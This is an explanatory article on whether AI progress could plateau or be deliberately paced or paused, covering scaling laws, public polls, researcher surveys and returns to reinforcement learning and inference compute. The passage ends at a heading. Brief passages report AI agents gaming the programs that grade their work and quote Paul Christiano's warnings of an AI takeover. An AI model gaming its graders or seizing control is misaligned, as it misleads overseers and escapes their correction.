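# Hoping That Language Models Stop Improving: Whether Slower AI Progress Is Desirable and What It Would Take

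## What is a capability plateau, and how does it differ from a pause?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models. The models also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers have released more capable models every few months for several years, and many people who find this frightening hope the improvement will stop.

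A capability plateau is a period of years in which the best models hardly improve at useful tasks although developers keep trying to improve them. A pause is a deliberate, temporary stop to training more capable models. Both would appear as a flat line on a chart of model ability, but only in a pause could developers make faster progress if they chose to. What would have to go flat depends on how developers build and improve models.

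### How developers make a model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the text so far. It outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets a model's weights. As Greene explains in *Compression and Intelligence* (2026), the weights start out random. The program takes a passage from the training data and predicts each token from the ones before it. It then computes a loss, a number for how badly the predictions matched the passage, and adjusts the weights a little to make the passage more probable. It repeats this over a very large body of text. Regularities that help with prediction, such as rules of grammar and facts about chemistry, end up in the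 weights without anyone entering them by hand. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this process produces.

The loss is simple to calculate. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The researcher shows the model "I really like", looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and does the same for the other tokens. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, so the loss is about 1.5. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or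 log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 4.6, roughly as if the model were choosing each time among four or five equally likely tokens.

The same number measures compression. According to Greene, a token with a probability of one half takes one bit to store and one with a probability of one quarter takes two, so a better predictor can store the same text in less space.

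For a fair measurement, the text has to be new to the model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI scored 13 of its models on the same set of code from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. Losses are hard to compare if they were measured on different texts or if the models split text into tokens differently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the problem with tokens.

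A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a checking program or another model scores the attempt. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer can greatly improve this stage without changing the loss.

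Developers can get better results from a model even after training ends. The model can reason at length in writing before it answers, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. Both methods use more inference compute, the computing used when a trained model works on a task. Engineers also put the model inside a harness, software that gives it tools and files and lets it run code. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply what it knows.

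### What developers increase

Developers improve language models by using more computing, more data and better methods. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reports that the computing used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, while the data has grown 2.6-fold a year. The number of parameters has also grown 2.4-fold a year, but a bigger model is mostly another way of using more computing. Better methods get more from the same computing and data. Some are mundane, such as Raschka's example of working out how much code to include in the training data.

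A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and computing. Each time developers multiply the computing by ten, and enlarge the model and the data to match, the loss falls by roughly the same proportion. Scaling therefore has diminishing returns, with each equal increase in an input reducing the loss by less than the one before. Diminishing returns alone do not make a plateau, since developers may keep multiplying their inputs or find better methods. If they did neither, the slowdown would soon be noticeable. Hobbs and colleagues add that scaling laws are trends in past data, not immutable rules, and do not guarantee that further scaling will bring practically useful gains.

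Human researchers have traditionally developed better methods. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* broadly divides the work that AI would take over into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training runs.

### Flat inputs and flat abilities

Pretraining loss is a measure of text prediction. To find out what a finished model can do, researchers give it tasks.

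METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the model takes. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein gives examples. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled the numbers that represent its tokens takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

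The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, scores 155, with an uncertainty range of 153 to 157. Anthropic calculates its own version, which includes internal benchmarks, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that those scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

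One of these measures can go flat while another climbs. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3. Although the two models have similar losses, GPT-4o scores 127 on the ECI and o3 scores 149. Reinforcement learning produced much of the difference. An observer who followed only the loss would have reported a plateau that people who gave both models a hard problem would not have noticed.

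The pattern extends beyond one pair of models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, the ECI still rose about half as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (52%, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

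A capability plateau would require finished models to stop getting usefully better, even after counting gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and the harness. A shortage of training text, or several years in which pretraining hardly improves, is a plateau in only one input.

### One curve under five conditions

Suppose the best model in the world scores 100 today on an index of ability, and the top score has been rising by 12 points a year. If the trend holds, it will reach 148 in four years. The table shows how the score would change under each of the five conditions that people tend to confuse. All the numbers are invented.

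| Condition | Shape of the curve | Score after four years | What developers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Rises 6 points a year | 124 | Anything; the word covers every cause |
| Capability plateau | Rises 1 point a year | 104 | Keep trying to improve models, with little success |
| Pacing | Rises in steps, 6 points a year on average | 124 | Limit the rate so that safety work can keep up |
| Pause | Flat for one year, then rises 12 points a year | 136 | Stop training more capable models for a time, then resume |
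| Halt | Flat | 100 | Stop, with no fixed end date |

Pacing and an ordinary slowdown reach the same score on the chart. Pacing is a deliberate kind of slowdown, in which developers follow some rule: they improve their models up to an agreed limit, wait until they can show that they understand and monitor them well enough, and then continue. This produces steps in the curve, which an outsider with only the chart might mistake for ordinary gaps between releases.

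The plateau and the halt are also hard to tell apart by eye, since they differ by four points after four years. During a plateau, though, companies keep buying chips and testing ideas, any of which might end it, while a halt ends only when someone decides to start again.

Real curves would be less tidy. New models arrive at intervals, so the best score always rises in steps, and a few months without improvement are normal. This is why a plateau is defined over years. A pause that covered only training would not be perfectly flat either, because engineers could still improve the harness or use more inference compute on existing models. After the pause, the curve might not resume at its old slope. Hardware or methods that build up unused while progress is held back form an overhang, which could allow a jump when training restarts.

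The distinction between pacing and a pause matters in practice because some of the best-known calls for slower progress are not calls to stop. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development and in the same passage asked for a slowdown, which is consistent because slowing development is different from stopping it.

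None of the five conditions would stop AI's role in society from changing. Hobbs and colleagues describe a scenario called "Progress Stalls", in which the abilities of the most advanced systems stay largely unchanged up to 2030. Even then, existing abilities continue to spread and developers keep building applications on them. In a separate scenario, "Progress Slows", the systems themselves still improve in small increments. A plateau would not remove the chatbots already in offices, so it would not help people who mainly fear those.

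### A limit or a decision

Someone who says "I hope AI stops getting better" may be hoping either that the technology will reach a limit or that people will choose to stop improving it, or at least to hold back.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, describes one version of a capability plateau in a scenario called "Plateau". AI hits technical barriers and settles into useful but narrow applications. Training data runs short, and agents learn to game the programs that check their work instead of mastering the tasks. This kind of plateau can happen without anyone agreeing to it. A pause or permanent halt happens when companies or governments decide to stop the technology from advancing, even though it could go further.

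Forecasts often don't distinguish a plateau from a pause. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, for example, groups possible futures by whether the rate of advance has slowed, continued or taken off, and a slower rate is consistent with either a plateau or a pause.

Evidence about scaling laws, or about supplies of data, chips, electricity and money, helps show whether a plateau is near, but it does not settle whether people should pause before reaching one. Questions of law, inspection and rivalry arise only for a pause. A company that slows down has to worry about competitors that do not, whereas a true technical limit would hold back every company that reached it, without enforcement.

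A plateau, like pacing or a pause, would leave more time for safety research and would delay whatever good stronger models might have done. Under pacing or a pause, the people in charge can say in advance what the time is for and what has to happen before progress resumes, whereas nobody would know how long a plateau would last, and developers would spend it trying to end it.

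## Who is frightened by AI progress, and do they want it to slow?

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and very few think it is advancing too slowly. Three polls in 2026 asked whether AI was moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and they gave almost the same result. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). YouGov (2026) polled Americans with *The Economist* at the end of May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults in late September.

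| Poll | Too quickly | About right | Too slowly | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May–June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers about pace, while many people in the other two polls did not, so the 8% in the last row isn't evidence of growing impatience. Excluding the undecided, the share answering "too quickly" is about 75% at Pew, 74% at YouGov and 65% at AP-NORC. People who are unsure may tend to pick the milder answers when they have to choose.

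The size of the party gap is also uncertain. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, while YouGov found 71% and 66%. Both polls found majorities in both parties.

General unease about AI has grown since 2021. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In 2021, when Pew's published trend begins, 37% were more concerned and 18% were more excited.

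British opinion looks similar. King's College London found that 41% of the UK public are afraid of AI and that 48% would rather avoid AI-based technologies altogether. Only 24% think AI is positive for humanity.

### Does "too fast" mean "slow down"?

Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it down. Pollsters who ask directly about slowing AI still find majorities in favour, but the size of the majority depends on what else is in the question.

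In March 2026, Ipsos found that 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, cites that result in a polling memo, along with an August 2023 YouGov survey in which 72% of voters preferred slowing development. Majority support for slowing AI therefore predates most of the models people now use.

In a poll reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), a higher share, 77%, wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if this delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if that meant mistakes. Because the question ties slowness to good work and speed to errors, some of the 77% may only have been objecting to mistakes.

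The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Both questions combine slower development with another popular idea, regulation in the first and proof of safety in the second. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), by contrast, reports that Americans want to slow development but not to stop it. Both results can be true, since a stop, unlike a pause, may be permanent, but they suggest that support for anything beyond a slowdown depends heavily on how it is described.

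Questions that mention a trade-off are a better test of support for caution. King's College London found that 66% of people in the UK support close regulation of AI firms even if it slows development and innovation. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59% of Americans chose strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation. Support for caution falls somewhat when questions set it against innovation, but a majority still favors it.

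These questions all concern pace or policy, not whether people hope the technology will reach a limit by itself, so the answers don't show how many people want a capability plateau.

### What people are afraid of

People who want slower AI may be worried about quite different things, and a plateau would help with some of them more than others.

**Loss of control.** About eight in ten US adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But only 22% of the people YouGov polled agreed with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), everyone on Earth will die, while 50% disagreed.

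Some public fears about AI concern misuse. Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure. When the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public about AI's harms in 2023, the top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Existing models can already contribute to all of these.

**Jobs.** Nearly eight in ten US adults believe AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and 6% expect it to increase them, according to a Bentley University and Gallup poll covered by Semafor. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, describing the fear: "I can just see a train of self-driving trucks 24/7". A plateau in AI progress would, at most, spare the jobs that only stronger models could do.

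**Loss of meaning.** The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 64.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not, and 59.4% agreed that it will cross boundaries that should not be crossed. This fear could persist even if AI were safe and everyone kept their income.

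Fast AI progress leaves people less time to retrain, write laws or notice that something is going wrong. Speed therefore usually adds to other worries, and few people name it as their main fear when they can answer in their own words.

Many frequent users of AI share these worries. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about it. Pew found that adults under 30, who are especially likely to use AI, were more likely than people over 50 to expect it to harm society over the next 20 years (48% against 37%).

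### What AI researchers think

The largest recent survey of AI researchers found less concern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had published AI papers. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Only 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the UK public in the Office for National Statistics survey.

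According to Tech Brew (2025), however, about four in ten of the researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour.

The survey also included an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into categories and could put one answer in several. The results for the fears discussed above were:

- malicious use, 10.6%, and careless or inappropriate use, 9.9%;
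- misinformation, 8.8%;
- jobs, 7.1%;
- alignment and control, 4.0%, and existential risk, 3.4%;
- speed, 1.6%;
- loss of human agency or meaning, 1.0%.

O'Donovan and colleagues treat the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the public debate. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers were naming one main worry. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of human extinction could still write "misinformation", which is already happening.

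In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). O'Donovan and colleagues object that the question assumes researchers have special access to the future and hides their uncertainty. That is a fair criticism of the numbers' precision, but a median of 5% does not mean researchers were unconcerned.

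Survey results also depend on who answers. When organisers of an AI risk event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the question, the median answer was around 50%, but people who attend such events are self-selected. Self-selection may also have affected the result of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, which had a response rate of only 7.6%, though it is hard to know in which direction.

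Some of the disagreement among experts may come from what they have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many highly skilled respondents had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. They may be underestimating the danger, or the people who study those concepts may be the ones who already feared AI.

A bigger problem is that both large surveys are old. O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers in June and July 2024, before reasoning models came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel questioned in April and May 2026. Among the panel's experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of its members from the general public. Roughly two-thirds of each group expected AI to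 make people worse at forming meaningful personal relationships.

### Warnings from inside the field

Some of the most alarming statements come from people who helped build the technology. Paul Christiano, who co-created the method of training language models from human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a public series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks.

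Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and control Earth as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after.

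He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also told most of his audience that "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident" (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). The second claim roughly follows from the first, because a healthy 40-year-old has well under a 1% chance of dying from ordinary causes in a given year, and even a fraction of a 10% risk would be larger.

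He is afraid because training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports this argument along with Hinton's warning that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control.

Christiano wants AI companies to immediately stop working on better algorithms. The heads of some of those companies, including Amodei, have also asked for a slowdown.

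Many other specialists share at least part of this concern, as two group statements show. In May 2023, many well-known AI scientists signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but included no call to slow AI development. The statement of October 2025, which Hinton also signed, went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Developers could still improve AI below that level.

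These statements show that some informed people are seriously afraid, but they can't be used to estimate what share of the field is, because the signatories and lecturers were not a random sample.

### People who are not frightened

In the three US polls, 19% to 27% of respondents were comfortable with the current pace of AI progress, and 1% to 8% wanted it to go faster.

Their reasons vary. Some expect large benefits. Researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey were enthusiastic about improvements in education and work. YouGov found that 65% of Americans agreed with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will open up ways of doing things we cannot yet imagine. Others see AI as an ordinary technology. When asked for a main worry, one researcher wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software," and 54% of Americans agreed with OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI will change jobs as earlier technologies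 did.

Another argument against slowing AI development, which President Trump has made, is that China might gain an advantage. This argument has limited public appeal so far. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China a highly important goal of US AI policy.

About 1% of the researchers' answers expressed a fear that progress would slow or stop. One researcher wrote, "The development of AI systems may get stalled after some years."

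### How hopes can distort the evidence

Wanting something to be true can make it seem more likely. The economist Guy Mayraz tested this by showing people charts of past wheat prices and asking them to predict a later price. Some played farmers, who earned more if the price was high, and others played bakers, who earned more if it was low. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy, yet the farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers. However, a 2007 review by the psychologists Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found good evidence for the effect in simple guessing games with cards and much less elsewhere.

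Wishful thinking about AI progress is easy because there are many measures of it and some are usually flat. A person who hopes for a plateau can point to a stretch without a major release, a benchmark on which scores have stopped rising, or the disappointed press reaction to GPT-5. The same person may dismiss a jump on another test as a trick. Each of these judgements could be reasonable on its own. The bias lies in accepting evidence of a plateau if it is merely plausible, while rejecting evidence of progress if any other explanation is possible.

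Investors and enthusiasts have the opposite incentive. Shareholders in AI companies gain when others expect rapid progress, and employees may want to believe their work is historic. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in their assessment of a technology. They also found that researchers who think human-level AI is inevitable are much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These researchers may expect the technology because they want it, but people may equally come to favour a technology because they think it is coming.

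Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median year was 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The public was also the least hopeful about AI's effects, so its later date could reflect wishful thinking, but a simpler explanation is that most people do not follow AI closely.

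All three groups also predicted the length of the longest such task that AI would manage by the end of 2026, and their medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, so on this question, at least, the optimists had not overestimated the speed of progress.

Wishful thinking cannot explain every forecast; Christiano, for example, expects dangerous AI soon and would much rather be wrong. But people who have spent years warning about a danger may have other reasons to overrate it, such as their reputation, so their forecasts need the same scrutiny as investors'.

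One safeguard is to decide before the next models appear what would count as a plateau. Someone who hopes for one could write down which tests matter, how small the gains would have to be, and over how many years. An enthusiast could write down what result would show that progress had stalled.

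## What evidence would show that scaling has reached diminishing returns?

Scaling laws already predict diminishing returns, so evidence of a plateau would have to show something worse than the expected decline. Either models would improve less with scale than the laws predict, or they would keep getting better at predicting text without becoming more useful. An observer needs to know the expected decline to recognise either one.

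### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the pretraining loss.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
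- A and a describe the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B and b describe the extra loss that comes from limited training data, and how fast it shrinks as D grows.

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The team tested its conclusions by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size and that much data, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Scaling cannot reduce E, so it can lower this loss by at most about 0.25.

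Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. A developer with 100 times the computing can therefore train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text, which lowers the loss to about 1.81. Multiplying the computing by 100 again lowers it to about 1.75. The second step takes a hundred times as much computing as the first and produces about half the improvement. The loss keeps falling gradually toward 1.69, with no point where progress abruptly stops.

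Returns run out much sooner if developers increase only one input. Before Chinchilla, developers trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. With training data fixed at that amount, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 1.94. Chinchilla's predicted loss is about the same, although it used no more computing than Gopher, an earlier model four times as large. An observer who followed only the older method could have predicted a plateau that a better balance between size and data would have removed.

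### When the forecast is wrong

A developer can use a scaling law to predict the loss of a large training run from smaller ones. If the large run's loss is clearly higher than predicted, scaling may be failing, or the forecast may have been bad.

The Chinchilla constants are an example. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours of dots in a published chart, refitted the formula, and found that the 2022 constants did not match the data. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13%, and the original fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. Their corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

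| Training computing | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 100 times as much | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 10,000 times as much | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Suppose a company had trained a model with 100 times Chinchilla's compute and reached a loss of 1.89. That would have been much worse than the 2022 constants predicted, but exactly what the corrected constants predict.

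The refitted formula still recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio hardly changes with scale because the exponents a and b are approximately equal, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

Predicting the loss itself is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the loss of larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. A missed forecast is therefore stronger evidence of diminishing returns if the developer based it on recent runs not much smaller than the final one, and if similar forecasts had been accurate before.

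The constants also don't carry over to other test texts. Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's code, far below either value of E.

### From lower loss to useful abilities

Loss, a model's average prediction error, could keep falling as predicted even after the progress people care about had stopped. The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies AI scaling at Oxford University, gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its loss would keep falling as it trained on more rhymes, but it would not become much more capable. Ord suspects that something a little like this has begun to happen with real training data, since models have already been trained on most of the books ever written.

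A small drop in loss may be enough for a model to complete a chain of reasoning that previously failed partway through. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4. The test for a plateau is therefore whether equal drops in loss still bring useful new abilities.

To find out whether scaling has reached diminishing returns, researchers need tests on which models can still improve, and there may be less room for improvement than the scores suggest. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a maximum reliability, set by how much of the right answer can be worked out from the information given. A request for a good poem doesn't determine the right answer the way a complete arithmetic problem does, because readers disagree about which poems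 are good. In Majumdar's comparison of benchmarks, most writing tests stopped distinguishing between the best models at scores well below the maximum, while mathematics tests did so only when top scores were nearly perfect. Scores that level off at 70% on a writing test could therefore reflect disagreement among graders rather than diminishing returns from scaling.

Whether gains appear to be shrinking also depends on the scale used to measure them. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost linearly, while time horizons have grown exponentially, although both measures cover many of the same models. One more point or one more hour may not always represent the same increase in ability. A claim that gains are shrinking should therefore compare them with the earlier trend on the same scale, not with an intuition about how fast a graph should rise.

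*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful method. It estimates a boundary, the score that only about 2% of open-weight models exceed at each level of pretraining compute, then checks whether later models did better. On four of six tests, the boundary fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, and the share of models above it was within two percentage points of the intended 2%. On hard mathematics, later models kept exceeding it. If the boundary stopped moving on every important test, better methods would no longer be adding much. Models could still improve with more compute, so this alone would not be a plateau.

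*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from one DeepSeek family, which differed in size but were otherwise similar, on simple problems of adjustable length. When the task was to add up a list of numbers, doubling the number of parameters increased the typical length of list a model could handle by a factor of about 1.6. These are diminishing returns, but the largest model could still handle lists almost 14 times as long as the smallest could. The larger models were not clearly more efficient in their use of tokens.

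### Returns to reinforcement learning

In October 2025 Ord argued that reinforcement learning, which had produced much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3, was becoming too expensive to scale much further.

The argument begins with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plotted accuracy on a version of AIME, an American school mathematics contest, against reinforcement learning compute in one chart and inference compute in the other. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord estimated that each covered about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

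Both lines were nearly straight on a scale where each step multiplies the computing by ten, and the line for reinforcement learning was half as steep. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would therefore take twice as many tenfold increases in computing, or 10,000 times as much in total. A later chart for o3 was consistent with this estimate, with accuracy rising from around 26% to 88% after about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

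These poor returns did not matter much at first, because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training costs. Ord supposed that it added about 1% to the cost of training o1. By July 2025, however, a chart from xAI suggested that the company had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining. If each uses one unit of computing, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from two units to eleven, or 5.5 times as much. Ord expected that the other leading companies could make perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase, and that any after that would be very expensive.

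Critics disputed Ord's premise that pretraining had already stalled. GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, had disappointed Ord, but one critic pointed out that GPT-4.5 scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on a test of software repair. Others argued that companies had moved their spending to reinforcement learning because it brought more improvement per dollar at the time, and that this did not mean pretraining had stopped working. Ord replied that benchmarks are replaced too quickly to settle the question, and that GPT-4 had clearly impressed people more than GPT-4.5 did.

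The 10,000-fold figure is also limited because it comes from one mathematics contest and describes the methods of 2024 and early 2025. Developers who find better practice problems or more reliable ways of scoring answers can improve models more with the same amount of computing.

No general stall has followed. The highest score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 150 in October 2025 to nearly 159 in March 2026, and Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026. The fear that both kinds of training would stall at once therefore looks premature. Ord may still be right about reinforcement learning, because gains from pretraining could be hiding its falling returns. Developers seldom publish how much computing they use for each kind of training.

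Diminishing returns might appear earlier on work that is hard to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Repeating these tasks with later models would show whether performance has plateaued or only started lower.

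### Returns to inference compute

Developers can also let a finished model work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured where this stops helping. The main experiment gave five sets of difficult tasks to six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could use 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, far more than most published tests allow. They could also submit several answers, and software summarised their earlier work when it became too long. The study added results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks.

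They counted a model as having plateaued if, near the end of its budget, it was gaining less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. The results varied widely:

- On HealthBench, a medical test, all six models plateaued within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points on average.
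- On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points.
- On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore hide progress, because it stops the newer models just as they begin to outperform the older ones.

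These results are limited because the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems and the average gain varied greatly between models. The main scores also gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct, which overstates the performance of a model that cannot identify its correct answers. The researchers also note that a flat curve might rise again with better tools or a different way of dividing the budget.

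Even when extra inference compute helps, someone has to pay for it each time the model is used. A comment on the Redwood Research blog suggests checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than time horizons. Suppose horizons grew tenfold in a year while the cost of running models on the longest tasks grew 60-fold. Each hour of skilled work would then cost six times as much, and progress would last only as long as customers accepted the rising price. A higher total cost for longer tasks is not a warning sign in itself, because people also charge more for a week's work than for a day's.

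### One company or all of them

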